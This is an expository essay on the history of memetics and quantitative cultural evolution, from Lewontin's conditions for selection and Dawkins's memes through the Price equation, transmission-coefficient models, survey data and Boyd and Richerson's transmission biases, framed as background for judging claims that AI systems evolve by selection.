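# Why memetics stalled, and what its failure implies for claims of selection among AI systems

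## Memes, replicators and the conditions for selection

Memetics was a research program that tried to explain culture as the evolution of memes. A meme is a unit of culture, such as a tune or a belief, that spreads as people copy it from one another. The zoologist Richard Dawkins coined the word in 1976, and over the next 25 years philosophers, psychologists, biologists and amateurs tried to build a science of memes. By about 2005 most of them had given up. In *What's the matter with memes?*, an essay from around that time, the anthropologist Robert Aunger found no real body of empirical research on memes apart from limited work on bird song.

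Quantitative cultural evolution, a rival program that began at about the same time as memetics, studies cultural change with population models, experiments and statistics. It does not assume that memes exist, and it produced the measurements that memetics lacked.

Since 2023, several authors have argued that AI systems also evolve by selection. Memetics was an earlier attempt to extend Darwin's theory beyond biology, so one way to judge the newer claims is to ask why memetics stalled and whether they repeat its faults. That takes some background on what selection requires and what Dawkins proposed.

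### Lewontin's conditions

Selection is change in a population that occurs because some variants leave more copies or descendants than others. The standard account of when it happens comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's argument to three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970). The first is variation, meaning that the individuals in a population differ from one another. The second is differences in reproductive success, meaning that different kinds of individuals survive and reproduce at different rates. The third is inheritance, meaning that offspring tend to resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce. While all three hold, the population will evolve.

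Inheritance in these conditions means only a correlation between parent and offspring, so it does not require DNA. Lewontin listed culture, alongside Mendel's genes, as a possible source of this correlation. Selection does not require scarcity either, although Darwin arrived at the idea through Malthus's work on overpopulation. Lewontin pointed out that two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use will still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

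Selection does not require living things. In experiments that Lewontin described, Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies RNA, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and some of the resulting mutants replicated faster than the original and took over the mixture. One mutant could withstand a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1, so equal starting amounts would reach a ratio of about 40,000 to one in the mutant's favor after an hour, if the ingredients lasted. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute and the ratio would stay the same. Fitness, the expected number of copies a variant leaves, therefore depends on the surroundings as well as on the variant.

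Lewontin also noted that selection works faster where differences in fitness pass more intact to descendants and where generations are shorter. A sperm cell passes on its information unchanged, whereas an animal that reproduces sexually mixes its genes with a partner's. A population may last for many generations of its members before it dies out or founds a colony, so he expected selection among populations to be weaker than selection among individuals in nearly every case.

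Lewontin also complained that biologists had produced a great deal of theory about selection on units other than the individual organism, from molecules up to whole communities, but almost no direct evidence for it. He found it remarkable that they widely accepted the idea anyway.

One of the few cases Lewontin thought well documented shows how much work such evidence takes. The Australian authorities introduced the myxoma virus to control rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Over the following years the deaths declined, partly because ordinary selection had made the rabbits more resistant, as researchers found when they exposed wild rabbits to laboratory strains of the virus. But when they infected laboratory rabbits with virus from the wild, they found that the virus had also become milder. Mildness gives a virus no advantage over a deadlier strain inside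 the same rabbit. Lewontin explained the change by treating the virus in each rabbit as a separate population. Mosquitoes spread the virus and do not bite dead rabbits, so a strain that kills quickly tends to die with its host. He predicted that bringing in a certain rabbit flea, which can spread the virus even after the rabbit has died, should stop the virus from growing milder, and he reported that the trial was under way. The argument is persuasive because the researchers tested for change in the virus separately from change in the rabbits, and because the flea trial could have proved it wrong.

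### Genes as replicators

Lewontin's conditions can apply to many kinds of unit, and biologists have disagreed over which one matters most. The American biologist George Williams argued in the 1960s that adaptations which seem to serve the good of the group nearly always serve individuals or their relatives. LSE's *Memes*, a note from a London School of Economics project on how facts travel, quotes the textbook author Mark Ridley on Williams's unusual definition of the gene as any length of chromosome that lasts long enough for selection to change its frequency. Such a gene has no fixed size and need not match the stretch of DNA that codes for one protein. A short stretch of chromosome can pass intact through many bodies, whereas each body dies and its particular combination of genes breaks up when it reproduces. Ridley remarked that Williams's usage makes it almost true by definition that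 the gene is the unit of selection.

Dawkins made this view famous, and argued that genes have their role because they are replicators, things that leave copies which pass on their structure. Aunger's *Introduction* to *Darwinizing Culture* (2000) gives a 1978 version of Dawkins's definition, in which a replicator is anything that interacts with its world in a way that produces copies of it. Dawkins's TIME essay *The Selfish Meme* (1999) adds that the copies must contain occasional errors and that the replicator must have some influence over its own chances of replication. This fuller definition covers Lewontin's conditions almost completely, since errors supply variation, influence supplies differences in reproductive success, and copying supplies inheritance.

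Dawkins called bodies "vehicles", which carry and protect replicators. The philosopher David Hull preferred the word "interactor", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains as something that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, causing some replicators to leave more copies than others. A gazelle that outruns a cheetah is an interactor, and the genes in its cells are replicators.

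Lewontin and Dawkins differ on what kind of inheritance selection needs, and this turned out to be important for culture. For Lewontin, it is enough that offspring resemble their parents, as tall parents tend to have tall children even though height itself is not copied. Dawkins looked for units behind the resemblance that leave copies of themselves, and he looked for the same kind of unit in culture.

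### The last chapter of *The Selfish Gene*

Dawkins (1976) discussed culture in the final chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, beginning with evidence that it changes by descent. Chaucer could not have talked with a modern Englishman, but some twenty generations of speakers link the two, and each generation could talk with the next. His best non-human example was the song of the saddleback, a bird that P. F. Jenkins had studied on islands off New Zealand. The males on one island had about nine songs among them, and each male sang one or a few. Jenkins compared fathers with sons and found that the songs were not inherited genetically. Young males learned them from neighbors. Occasionally a bird changed the pitch of a note or dropped one by mistake, and the new song then stayed stable for years while younger birds learned it. Jenkins called these events cultural mutations.

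The saddleback is a better example than any of the human ones in the chapter, because Jenkins could list the songs, say which birds sang them and notice when a new one appeared. Birdsong is also the only field in which Aunger later found any established research on memes.

Dawkins wanted a short noun that sounded like "gene" for the replicator in human culture, so he shortened "mimeme", from a Greek root related to imitation, to "meme". His examples were tunes, ideas, catch-phrases, clothes fashions, and ways of making pots or building arches. He wrote that memes spread by imitation "in the broad sense", as when a scientist hears a good idea and passes it to other brains by mentioning it in lectures and articles.

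Dawkins wanted such a unit because he was dissatisfied with how other Darwinians explained culture. They explained cultural practices by their biological advantages, so that tribal religion, for example, existed because it held a hunting group together. Dawkins found these explanations plausible but insufficient to account for the differences between human cultures. He proposed instead that a cultural trait may have evolved simply because it is advantageous to itself.

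Dawkins's clearest illustration is celibacy. A gene for celibacy would soon disappear, except in special circumstances like those of the social insects, but a meme for celibacy might do well. Priests might pass it to boys who have not yet decided what to do with their lives, and marriage might take up time that a priest could spend influencing his flock. The idea of celibacy would then spread better than the idea of marriage, even though its carriers had no children. Dawkins offered this only for the sake of argument and gave no figures on priests. Still, explanations based on genes and on memes lead to different expectations here, and in principle somebody could have checked them.

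The idea of God is a harder case for Dawkins. He attributed its long survival to its great psychological appeal: it gives a superficially plausible answer to deep questions and promises that the next world may put right the injustices of this one. Colleagues objected that this begged the question, because they wanted to know why brains find the idea appealing and expected the answer to come from an advantage to genes. Dawkins replied that biologists explain things by gene advantage only because genes are replicators, and that genes need not always be the only replicators. His reply reasonably defends asking what benefits a meme, but it leaves open how anyone would measure an idea's appeal except by how far the idea had spread. If that were the only measure, appeal could not explain the spread.

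Dawkins also saw a difficulty in identifying what a meme competes with. A gene competes with its alleles, the alternative versions that can occupy the same place on a chromosome, but memes have neither chromosomes nor alleles. He answered that memes compete for the time and attention of human brains, and also for airtime, newspaper columns and library shelves. This is a general reason to expect rivalry, but we can't tell from it which memes are rivals.

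### Fidelity, fecundity and longevity

Dawkins listed three qualities that make any replicator successful. Longevity is how long copies last. The longevity of a single copy matters little. The version of "Auld Lang Syne" in his own head would die with him, but he expected copies of the tune to exist on paper and in other heads for centuries. He thought fecundity, the rate at which copies appear, was much more important. He suggested measuring it by counting the references to a scientific idea in journals each year, the people whistling a tune in the street, or the sales of a style of women's shoe.

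The remaining quality is copying fidelity, how closely a copy matches its source. "Here I must admit that I am on shaky ground," Dawkins wrote. Scientists usually change an idea somewhat when they pass it on, and he had himself reworked the biologist Robert Trivers's ideas and blended them with other people's. Genes are passed on whole or not at all, while ideas seemed to him to mutate constantly and to mix.

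Dawkins had two answers to this doubt. The first was that the blending might be an illusion. Children of a black and a white parent have skin of an intermediate color, as if the parents' genes had mixed, but many separate genes each have a small effect. Perhaps ideas, too, consist of many small units that stay intact. The example shows that traits can appear to blend even when the units behind them do not. But breeding experiments had given independent evidence of genes, and Dawkins had no such evidence of units of ideas.

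His other answer concerned what belongs to a meme. No two biologists understand Darwin's theory in exactly the same way, and few learned it from Darwin's own words. Dawkins proposed that the meme is the essential basis shared by everyone who understands the theory, so the differences between them are by definition not part of it. This definition guarantees fidelity. However badly people garble an idea, whatever they still share counts as perfectly copied. A claim about fidelity can only be tested if someone fixes the content of the meme before looking at the copies.

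The size of the unit raises the same sort of problem, because if a tune is one meme, it is unclear how many memes make up a symphony. Dawkins admitted to using the same "verbal trick" as earlier in the book, where he had followed Williams and treated the gene as a unit of convenience. A phrase from Beethoven's Ninth counts as one meme if it is distinctive enough for a radio station to use as a call-sign, and two parts of a theory can count as one meme if almost everyone who believes one also believes the other. The trick has an empirical basis for chromosomes, because geneticists can measure how often a stretch of DNA breaks up between generations. Nobody had such a rate for symphonies, and the question of what a meme is occupied memeticists for the next two decades.

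Dawkins did not mean the meme idea to bear much weight, by his own later account. "For me the original mission was negative," he wrote in the TIME essay. He had spent a whole book on genes and feared that readers would think the theory was about DNA molecules, so he took a second replicator from culture to show that it was not. Aunger agrees, and cites a 1982 remark by Dawkins that the main value of the meme idea may lie more in sharpening our view of genetic selection than in helping us to understand culture. The psychologist Blackmore, who did try to build a full theory of memes, also accepts in *Gene and Meme* (2018) that Dawkins wanted to illustrate a general Darwinian principle, and she concludes that critics who attack the analogy with genes have missed the point.

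Dawkins's chapter on memes is inconsistent about how literally to take them. He calls his account speculative and says that the gene enters it only as an analogy. But he also quotes with approval his colleague N. K. Humphrey's claim that memes are living structures technically, not just metaphorically, and he writes that once brains can imitate, memes "will automatically take over". Such passages gave readers some reason to see a research program in the chapter. In 1999 Dawkins said he had always been open to the possibility that the meme might grow into a proper hypothesis of the human mind.

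### The Price equation

The doubt about fidelity has a precise form, which Dawkins did not use. The American George Price published it in the early 1970s. The Price equation splits the change in a trait's average into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect transmission:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The symbols stand for the following.

- z is the value of the trait in one parent. For a belief, z can be 1 if the person holds it and 0 if not. A "parent" here is anyone or anything that others copy.
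- z̄ is the average of z over all the parents. With values of 1 and 0, it is simply the share of parents who have the trait.
- w is the number of copies or descendants that one parent leaves, and w̄ is its average over all the parents.
- Δz is the average value of the trait among one parent's copies, minus that parent's own value. It is zero when copying is perfect.
- E means the average over all the parents.
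- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z: the average of their product, minus the product of their averages. It is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more copies.
- Δz̄ is the change in the average from the parents to the copies.

A parent with value z leaves w copies whose average value is z + Δz. The average over all the copies is therefore E(w(z + Δz))/w̄, which equals E(wz)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄. Subtracting the old average z̄ gives the change. Since E(wz) − w̄z̄ is the covariance of w and z, the result is the equation above.

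The Price equation follows from definitions alone, so no observation can contradict it. It also does not distinguish merit from luck, because the covariance is positive whenever parents with a trait leave more copies, even if they do so by accident.

If four parents with trait values 1, 1, 0 and 0 leave 3, 3, 1 and 1 copies, the average value is 0.50 and the average number of copies is 2. The average of wz, the number of copies times the trait value, is (3 + 3 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.5, so the covariance is 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the selection term is 0.5/2 = 0.25. With perfect copying the other term is zero, so the trait's share rises from 0.50 to 0.75, which matches a direct count of six carriers among the eight copies.

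If 40% of the carriers' copies lose the trait, Δz is −0.4 for each carrier and 0 for the others. E(wΔz) is then (3 × −0.4 + 3 × −0.4)/4 = −0.6, and the transmission term is −0.30. The selection term is still 0.25, so the sum is −0.05. The share falls to 0.45, although selection favors the trait as strongly as before.

| Carriers' copies that lose the trait | Selection term | Transmission term | Trait's share among the copies |
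|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| One third | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 40% | +0.25 | −0.30 | 0.45 |

The trait's share falls below one half if more than a third of the carriers' copies lose it. Carriers leave six of the eight copies, and four must have the trait to keep its share at one half, so two of the six can lose it.

The trait survives a 40% loss rate, though. If each carrier leaves three copies and everyone else leaves one in every round, and nobody gains the trait without copying it, its share drifts down from 0.45 and settles at 0.40. At that share, the average parent leaves 1.8 copies and a carrier leaves 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 copies that still have the trait, so the share stays constant. The trait disappears only if the loss rate reaches two thirds, because a carrier then leaves at most one copy with the trait, no more than a non-carrier leaves in total.

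So how accurately memes must be copied to evolve by selection depends on how strongly selection favors them. A trait can hold its share as long as its advantage makes up for its losses. In the example, carriers leave one and a half times the average number of copies, and the trait can lose a third of those copies without losing its share. A trait whose carriers leave 1% more copies than average can lose only about 1% of them. Dawkins had no estimate of how accurately ideas are copied or how strongly selection favors them.

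Transmission can also make a trait more common. If all four parents leave two copies each, there is no selection. Now suppose 20% of the non-carriers' copies acquire the trait, perhaps because people easily come up with the idea for themselves. The share of carriers rises from 0.50 to 0.60, and someone who counted only how many people held the idea could easily attribute the rise to selection. In the earlier example, the same person would see a decline from 0.50 to 0.45 and conclude that selection was working against a trait it actually favored. To tell the cases apart, one has to know who copied from whom and what changed in the copying.

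## Mathematical models of cultural transmission, 1973 to 1985

Three years before *The Selfish Gene* appeared, the Stanford geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman began to model who learns what from whom. In *Models for cultural inheritance. I. Group mean and within group variation* (1973), they imagined a trait that people take partly from a parent and partly from the group around them, and worked out how its average and variation would change over the generations. Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues (2024), in *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution*, treat this paper and another that the pair published in 1973 as the start of the field.

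### The dispute over IQ

*Cultural versus biological inheritance* (Shen and Feldman, 2021) traces Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's work on cultural transmission to 1972, when the psychologist Arthur Jensen and the physicist William Shockley were telling the American public that Black Americans did worse than white Americans on IQ tests because of their genes. Their main evidence was heritability, the fraction of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences, which they put at 80 to 90% for IQ. Researchers calculated heritability from how closely relatives resemble one another. But children also learn from their parents, so relatives might resemble one another even if genes made no difference.

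Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman modeled a child's score on a trait as the sum of a contribution from the child's genes, a multiple of the parents' average score, and chance. Suppose everyone has the same genes for the trait, and children learn from their parents so that they score, on average, half as far above or below the population average as their parents do. A plot of children's scores against their parents' average then has a slope of 0.5. A geneticist who ignored learning would read that slope as a heritability of 50%, though the true figure is zero.

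One group that left out cultural transmission estimated the heritability of IQ at 0.75 and then at 0.67. Shen and Feldman report that researchers who later allowed for cultural transmission, and for the tendency of similar people to marry each other, estimated it at about 0.3.

### Four coefficients

Children get genes only from their parents, but they can learn ideas from other people too. Learning from parents is called vertical transmission, learning from other adults of the parents' generation, such as teachers, is oblique, and learning from people of one's own age is horizontal. The route affects the speed of change. *Why Did Memetics Fail?* (Chvaja 2020) explains that one person who teaches many can establish a trait very quickly, while pressure from many people on one learner tends to preserve what the population already does.

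The early models were simple. Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza (1976), in *Cultural and Biological Evolutionary Processes, Selection for a Trait under Complex Transmission*, divided people into "skilled" and "unskilled" and let one parent in each couple do the teaching. The same equations covered a child who catches a disease from a parent. By 1981 the two had a whole book of such models. The basic one in Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* concerns a trait that a person either has or lacks, such as going to church. The book's *List of Symbols* includes four transmission coefficients, each of which is the probability that a child acquires the trait from a given kind of couple:

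- b3, if both parents have it;
- b2, if only the father has it;
- b1, if only the mother has it;
- b0, if neither has it.

If a share p of the adults have the trait, and people choose partners without regard to it, then both partners have it in p² of the couples. Only the father has it in p(1 − p) of them, only the mother in another p(1 − p), and neither in (1 − p)². If all couples have the same number of children, the share in the next generation is

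p′ = b3p² + (b1 + b2)p(1 − p) + b0(1 − p)²

With invented values of 0.9 for b3, 0.5 for both b1 and b2, and 0.1 for b0, a trait that 40% of the parents have appears in 42% of the children.

| Who has the trait | Share of couples | Chance that a child acquires it | Contribution to p′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parents | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.144 |
| Only the father | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.120 |
| Only the mother | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.120 |
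| Neither | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.036 |
| All couples | 1.00 | | 0.420 |

With these values the equation simplifies to p′ = 0.1 + 0.8p. The share rises from 0.40 to 0.42, 0.436 and 0.449 over three generations, closing a fifth of the remaining gap to 0.50 each time. At 0.50 it stops changing, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, and it would settle there from any starting point. A trait can therefore keep a constant share of a population even though one in ten children of two carriers fails to pick it up, because other children acquire it when neither parent has it.

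The simplification works because the parents' effects are additive. In the example, a mother with the trait raises the child's chance of having it by 0.4 whether or not the father has it. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman measured departures from this pattern by B = b0 + b3 − b1 − b2, which is zero when the effects are additive.

Mixed couples matter most when the other coefficients are extreme. If children of two carriers always acquire the trait (b3 = 1) and children of two non-carriers never do (b0 = 0), the change in each generation is (b1 + b2 − 1)p(1 − p). The trait spreads to everyone if more than half of the children of mixed couples acquire it, and dies out if fewer than half do.

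Whether this is selection depends on how one assigns children to parents. If a child counts as a descendant of both parents, every parent has equally many descendants, and the Price equation puts the whole change in the transmission term. If the child counts as a descendant only of the parent it copied, carriers have more descendants, and the equation puts the same change in the selection term. Both methods give the same p′, so Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman could predict it without deciding whether the change was selection.

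Their framework also gives the recruitment rate that celibacy, Dawkins's example, would need to persist. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman let the Darwinian fitness of a trait's carriers differ from other people's by a factor of 1 + s. A trait that reduces its carriers' number of children by a fifth (s = −0.2), and that people acquire only from a parent, can still spread from a low starting point if b1 + b2 is greater than 1.25, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Complete celibacy can't pass from parent to child. In a population of constant size, it keeps its share only if each celibate person recruits, on average, one person from another family. A religious order's records might show whether its members do.

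### The 1982 survey

Researchers can estimate the four coefficients by asking children and their parents the same questions. Cavalli-Sforza, Feldman and colleagues did this with undergraduate biology students in *Theory and Observation in Cultural Transmission* (*Science*, 1982). Tamariz, Walker and colleagues, who ran a modern version of the study in *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* (2026), describe the original. The original questionnaire had 38 questions, mostly yes-or-no, about religion, politics, sports, entertainment, habits and beliefs, including whether the student attended church and whether the student believed in UFOs. The students recruited their parents and two friends, one male and one female, to answer the same questions. Both parents of 203 students and both friends of 98 responded.

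The students resembled their parents most in religion (correlation 0.57), then in politics (0.32), entertainment, sports, beliefs and habits. They generally resembled their friends less, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.20, though in sports and beliefs they resembled friends slightly more than parents. According to *How can you capture cultural dynamics?*, a later review of research methods, the effects of mothers and fathers mostly added up, so B was usually close to zero and the simple form of the recursion was a fair approximation.

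These correlations do not directly measure copying. A student may share a parent's politics because of genes, or because the family lives in a place where most people vote the same way. The survey was open to the objection Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman had raised against the IQ studies, since the parents had supplied both the genes and the upbringing. Friends may also resemble each other because people choose friends who are already like them.

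The results for parents held up, however. Tamariz and colleagues surveyed students at the University of Western Australia between 2020 and 2023 and found correlations with parents of 0.59 for religiosity and 0.31 for politics, almost the same as the American figures from forty years earlier. Friends resembled one another more than in the American data, with correlations of 0.41 for religiosity and 0.24 for politics.

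Tamariz and colleagues also calculated transmission coefficients, but for parents and friends instead of mothers and fathers. They had 582 students with answers from at least one parent and at least one friend. The shares of students with strong environmental attitudes and with strong environmental habits were as follows.

| Who has the trait | Number of students | Share of students with the trait |
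|---|---|---|
| Parents and friends | 156 | 0.71 |
| Parents only | 119 | 0.51 |
| Friends only | 122 | 0.54 |
| Neither | 185 | 0.38 |

The effects are again nearly additive, since 0.71 + 0.38 is 1.09 and 0.51 + 0.54 is 1.05. Family and friends do not account for every case, because the bottom row shows that more than a third of the students had the trait when neither their parents nor their friends did.

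In another of their results, the students' friends resembled the students' parents and grandparents in religiosity, although the friends had no direct connection with them. Tamariz and colleagues suggest that the population falls into religious clusters, in which Protestant students, for instance, tend to have Protestant families and friends. People in the same cluster can therefore look as if they had copied one another without having met.

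It helps to study skills that people learn from someone they can name. The anthropologist Barry Hewlett and Cavalli-Sforza did this in 1986 among the Aka, a foraging people of the Central African Republic. They estimated that parents were extremely important teachers of subsistence skills, and Fogarty and colleagues report that later studies replicated the finding.

### Guided variation and the transmission biases

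The coefficients describe how often people acquire a trait but not why. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson added the learner's psychology to the models. They published their first paper on culture in 1976 and the book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* in 1985.

Guided variation occurs when people learn something from others, change it based on their own experience, and pass on the changed version. For example, a farmer who learned to sow in March finds that April works better and teaches others to sow then. If a fraction a of the people who lack a trait discover it for themselves in each generation, the share of people with the trait rises from p to p′ = p + a(1 − p) in one generation. With a = 0.1, a trait that 1% of people have rises to almost 11% in the next generation.

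A transmission bias is a tendency to copy some variants or some people more than others. Under content bias, learners compare the variants they see and prefer one, perhaps because it works better or is easier to remember. In the simplest version, a trait's frequency changes from p to p′ = p + cp(1 − p), where c is the strength of the preference. With c = 0.1, a trait that 1% of people have reaches only about 1.1% after one round of transmission, because few learners see it. Like natural selection, content bias needs existing variation, while guided variation produces its own. In the Price equation, content bias appears as selection and guided variation as a change during transmission.

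Under prestige bias, learners choose whom to copy and then copy much of what that person does. An apprentice who admires a successful hunter may copy the hunter's arrows, lucky charm and way of walking. The charm then spreads without anyone comparing it with others. Someone who only counted charms might conclude that people found this one especially appealing.

Conformist copying means adopting the most common variant at a rate higher than its share of the population. Copying a person at random isn't conformist, because if 60% of people have a trait, random copiers acquire it 60% of the time and its share stays the same.

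Boyd and Richerson's model of conformity can be derived by supposing that each learner looks at three people. If all three have the trait, the learner adopts it, and if none has it, the learner does not. When two of the three have it, a random copier adopts it with probability 2/3, and a conformist with probability 2/3 + D/3. When only one has it, the conformist's probability is 1/3 − D/3. D runs from 0, for random copying, to 1, for always following the majority. Multiplying each probability by the chance of meeting that group of three, and adding the results, gives

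p′ = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

With p = 0.6 and D = 0.5, the added term is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024, so the share rises to 0.624. If p is 0.4, the last factor is negative and the share falls to 0.376. The majority variant gains whatever its content, and a split between the variants stays unchanged only if it is exactly even.

Conformity can therefore keep a better variant from spreading. If the effects of content bias and conformity add, the frequency p of a variant with c = 0.1 in a population with D = 0.5 changes by p(1 − p)(0.1 + 0.5(2p − 1)), which is negative when p is below 0.4. The better variant declines unless something else first raises its frequency above 40%. Two neighboring villages could then keep different customs for a long time because learners in each follow the local majority, even though one custom would win if all learners judged on merit.

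### Behavior outside, unknown contents inside

All these equations need a trait that an observer can recognize, but not an account of how the brain stores it. *The Value of W, or, Interdisciplinary Engagements on Culture*, an essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes Feldman's defense of "observable units of culture". He meant behaviors or customs that follow statistical rules of transmission, not grand ideas such as monotheism.

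Boyd and Richerson's successors defined culture less strictly. In *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, Henrich and McElreath (2003) describe culture as information in people's brains that they learn from one another, but they did not have to know what form it takes there. Two people may go to church for different reasons, one out of faith and one to please a spouse, and a model of churchgoing can still forecast attendance from the four coefficients. But if believers pass on the habit more reliably than those who go to please a spouse, the coefficients are averages over both kinds of people and will shift as the mixture changes.

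Boyd and Richerson also had a mathematical reason for doing without gene-like units. Dawkins had worried that ideas blend, and biologists before the rediscovery of Mendel's work had a similar worry about bodies, because blending seems to destroy the variation that selection needs. McElreath and Henrich (2006), in *Modeling Cultural Evolution*, give the answer from Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book. Suppose that the trait is a quantity, such as the length of an arrow, and that each learner adopts the average of what two people do but misjudges each of them by a random amount. If V is the variance of the trait, a measure of how widely it is spread, and ε is the variance of the errors, then after one round of learning

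V′ = ½(V + ε)

With perfect observation, ε is zero, and blending halves the variance every generation until everyone makes the same arrow. With errors, the variance settles at ε. If ε is 1 and the variance starts at 4, it goes to 2.5, 1.75 and 1.375 on its way to 1. By then, half the variance comes from differences between the people learners copied, and half from new errors. Learners still resemble their teachers, so Lewontin's condition of inheritance holds, although the model has no discrete units or exact copying. Joseph Henrich and Boyd extended the argument to larger copying errors in 2002.

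### When copying pays the learner

Dawkins wanted to know how a cultural trait benefits itself. Boyd and Richerson also wanted to know what people gain by learning from others, since natural selection must have shaped the ability to do so. That ability has disadvantages, including the need for a brain that can manage it and the risk of copying something useless.

Henrich and McElreath report that in most models social learning does best when the environment changes over tens or hundreds of generations. If the environment stays the same for thousands of generations, genes can adapt to it without any learning, and if it changes every generation, what older people know is already out of date.

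*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, complicated the usual argument that copying helps a species because it spares people the effort of finding things out for themselves. Its thought experiment shows that natural selection can produce ways of transmitting culture that are not adaptive. Henrich and McElreath explain the reasoning, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose the right behavior is worth 10 and working it out alone reduces that by 3, so a person who learns alone ends up with 7. A copier avoids that loss but gets the 10 only if the person copied is doing the right thing.

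When copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy has checked the facts, so their average payoff is almost 10. As copiers become common, they increasingly copy one another, and fewer of them notice when conditions change. Their numbers grow until only 70% of copied behavior is right. Copiers then average 7, the same payoff everyone had before copying began. Copying spreads because it benefits the individual, but it leaves the population no better off.

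Boyd and Richerson later showed two ways out of this. Copying raises the average if people learn alone when that is easy and reliable and copy otherwise, or if copying lets them accumulate skills that nobody could work out in one lifetime. Henrich and McElreath think the accumulation of skills matters much more, and illustrate it with Robert Burke's 1860 expedition across Australia. Stranded on the way back, Burke and two companions saw the Yantruwanta, the local Aboriginal people, making bread from a fern called nardoo. They tried to do the same, but didn't know how to remove the poison. Burke and one companion died, and the third survived because the Yantruwanta took him in. The story shows that intelligent, desperate men couldn't rediscover the method in a few months, but a theory of cumulative culture also has to explain how the Yantruwanta's ancestors arrived at it, and the story can't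 show that.

### Laboratory tests

According to Chvaja, Henrich and colleagues argue that natural selection favors people who copy the successful or the majority, because they are more likely to learn something useful than people who copy someone at random.

Richard McElreath and colleagues tested such copying habits in the laboratory in 2008. Chvaja reports that participants who knew how well others were doing imitated the more successful ones. When the people they could copy had done equally well on average, participants conformed by imitating the more common strategy.

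Experiments like these can supply the record that surveys lack, because the experimenter controls whose choices each participant sees. The experimenter can also rule out shared genes and old friendships as explanations. But participants can usually pick the more common strategy without being conformist in Boyd and Richerson's sense. If four of the five people a participant can see have made the same choice, a participant who copies one of the five at random will make that choice 80% of the time. To show that D is above zero, an experimenter needs enough decisions to tell 80% from, say, 90%.

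Success is also easier to see in an experiment than in everyday life. A participant may be able to compare other players' results directly, while a young person choosing a religion or a trade has to guess who has done well and which of their habits contributed. D may differ between kinds of decision, so an estimate from a laboratory task can't simply be used in a model of churchgoing.

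## The attempt to say what a meme is, 1982 to 2000

Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's equations can forecast churchgoing whether people go out of faith or to please a spouse. But memeticists held that culture evolves for the benefit of the things people copy, so they had to say what those things are. They tried for about twenty years and never agreed on an answer.

### From an illustration to a program

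Chvaja, drawing on the historian Jeremy Burman, reports that memes became famous only about a decade after Dawkins's chapter, and that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett were largely responsible for their fame. In 1982 the two reprinted parts of *The Selfish Gene* in *The Mind's I*, a popular anthology about minds. Dawkins had used memes to show that genes need not be the only replicators. In the anthology, the same idea looked more like a theory of what minds contain, and the editors did not explain the change.

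In notes for the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins wrote that he was not sure whether human culture has what Darwinian evolution needs. Dennett went much further in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), where he defended the hypothesis that human consciousness is itself a huge complex of memes. Dawkins quotes this in his TIME essay and admits that he had not known how ambitious a theory of memes could become.

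The most ambitious version was Blackmore's book *The Meme Machine* (1999), whose main argument she restates in *The meme's eye view* (2000). Once our ancestors could imitate, the best imitators picked up the most useful skills. Other people did well to copy them, and perhaps to choose them as mates, so genes for skilled imitation spread. But the admired imitators also had songs, dances and headdresses that did nothing for survival, and people copied those too. Competition among memes then directed genetic evolution, and the result was a brain about three times as large as one would expect in an ape of human size. Blackmore wrote that brain scans would count against this argument if they showed that imitation does not need much of the brain.

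The *Journal of Memetics* opened on the web in May 1997 and lasted until 2005. Edmonds (1997), in *Announcement and CFP*, presented it as the first peer-reviewed journal devoted to memetics. It was free to read, at least two referees had to approve each paper, and Dawkins, Dennett, Hull and the writer Aaron Lynch sat on its advisory board. Edmonds suggested that Dawkins's vague first description might explain why researchers disagreed about what a meme is, and hoped that debate in the journal would settle the question. Empirical research was one of six topics listed for papers. The first issue carried four papers, including one on the minimal requirements for a Darwinian process and one on reuniting philosophy.

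Speel (1998), in *CFP Memetics symposium*, invited researchers to a meeting in Namur, Belgium, that August, and hoped that integrating their approaches would help establish memetics as a recognized science. Michael Best of MIT, in his abstract in the *Memetics Symposium* program, listed the fundamental questions for a theory of memes, starting with what makes up a meme.

### In the brain or outside it

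Dawkins's original examples mixed ideas with behavior and objects. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), he narrowed the definition to "a unit of information residing in a brain". He treated behavior and objects as effects of memes, as bodies are effects of genes.

The neuroscientist Juan Delius tried to say what a meme would be physically. Chvaja explains that Delius located memes in patterns of connections between nerve cells, but identified the meme with the meaning that a pattern stores. The same meme could therefore exist as different patterns in different brains, just as a song can be on vinyl or on a compact disc. Delius published a picture of what the wiring might look like, and Dawkins, who had always felt uneasy about spelling this out, was relieved that a brain scientist had done it. But the picture was a conjecture, and if one meme can take many physical forms, finding one form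 would not help a researcher recognize the others.

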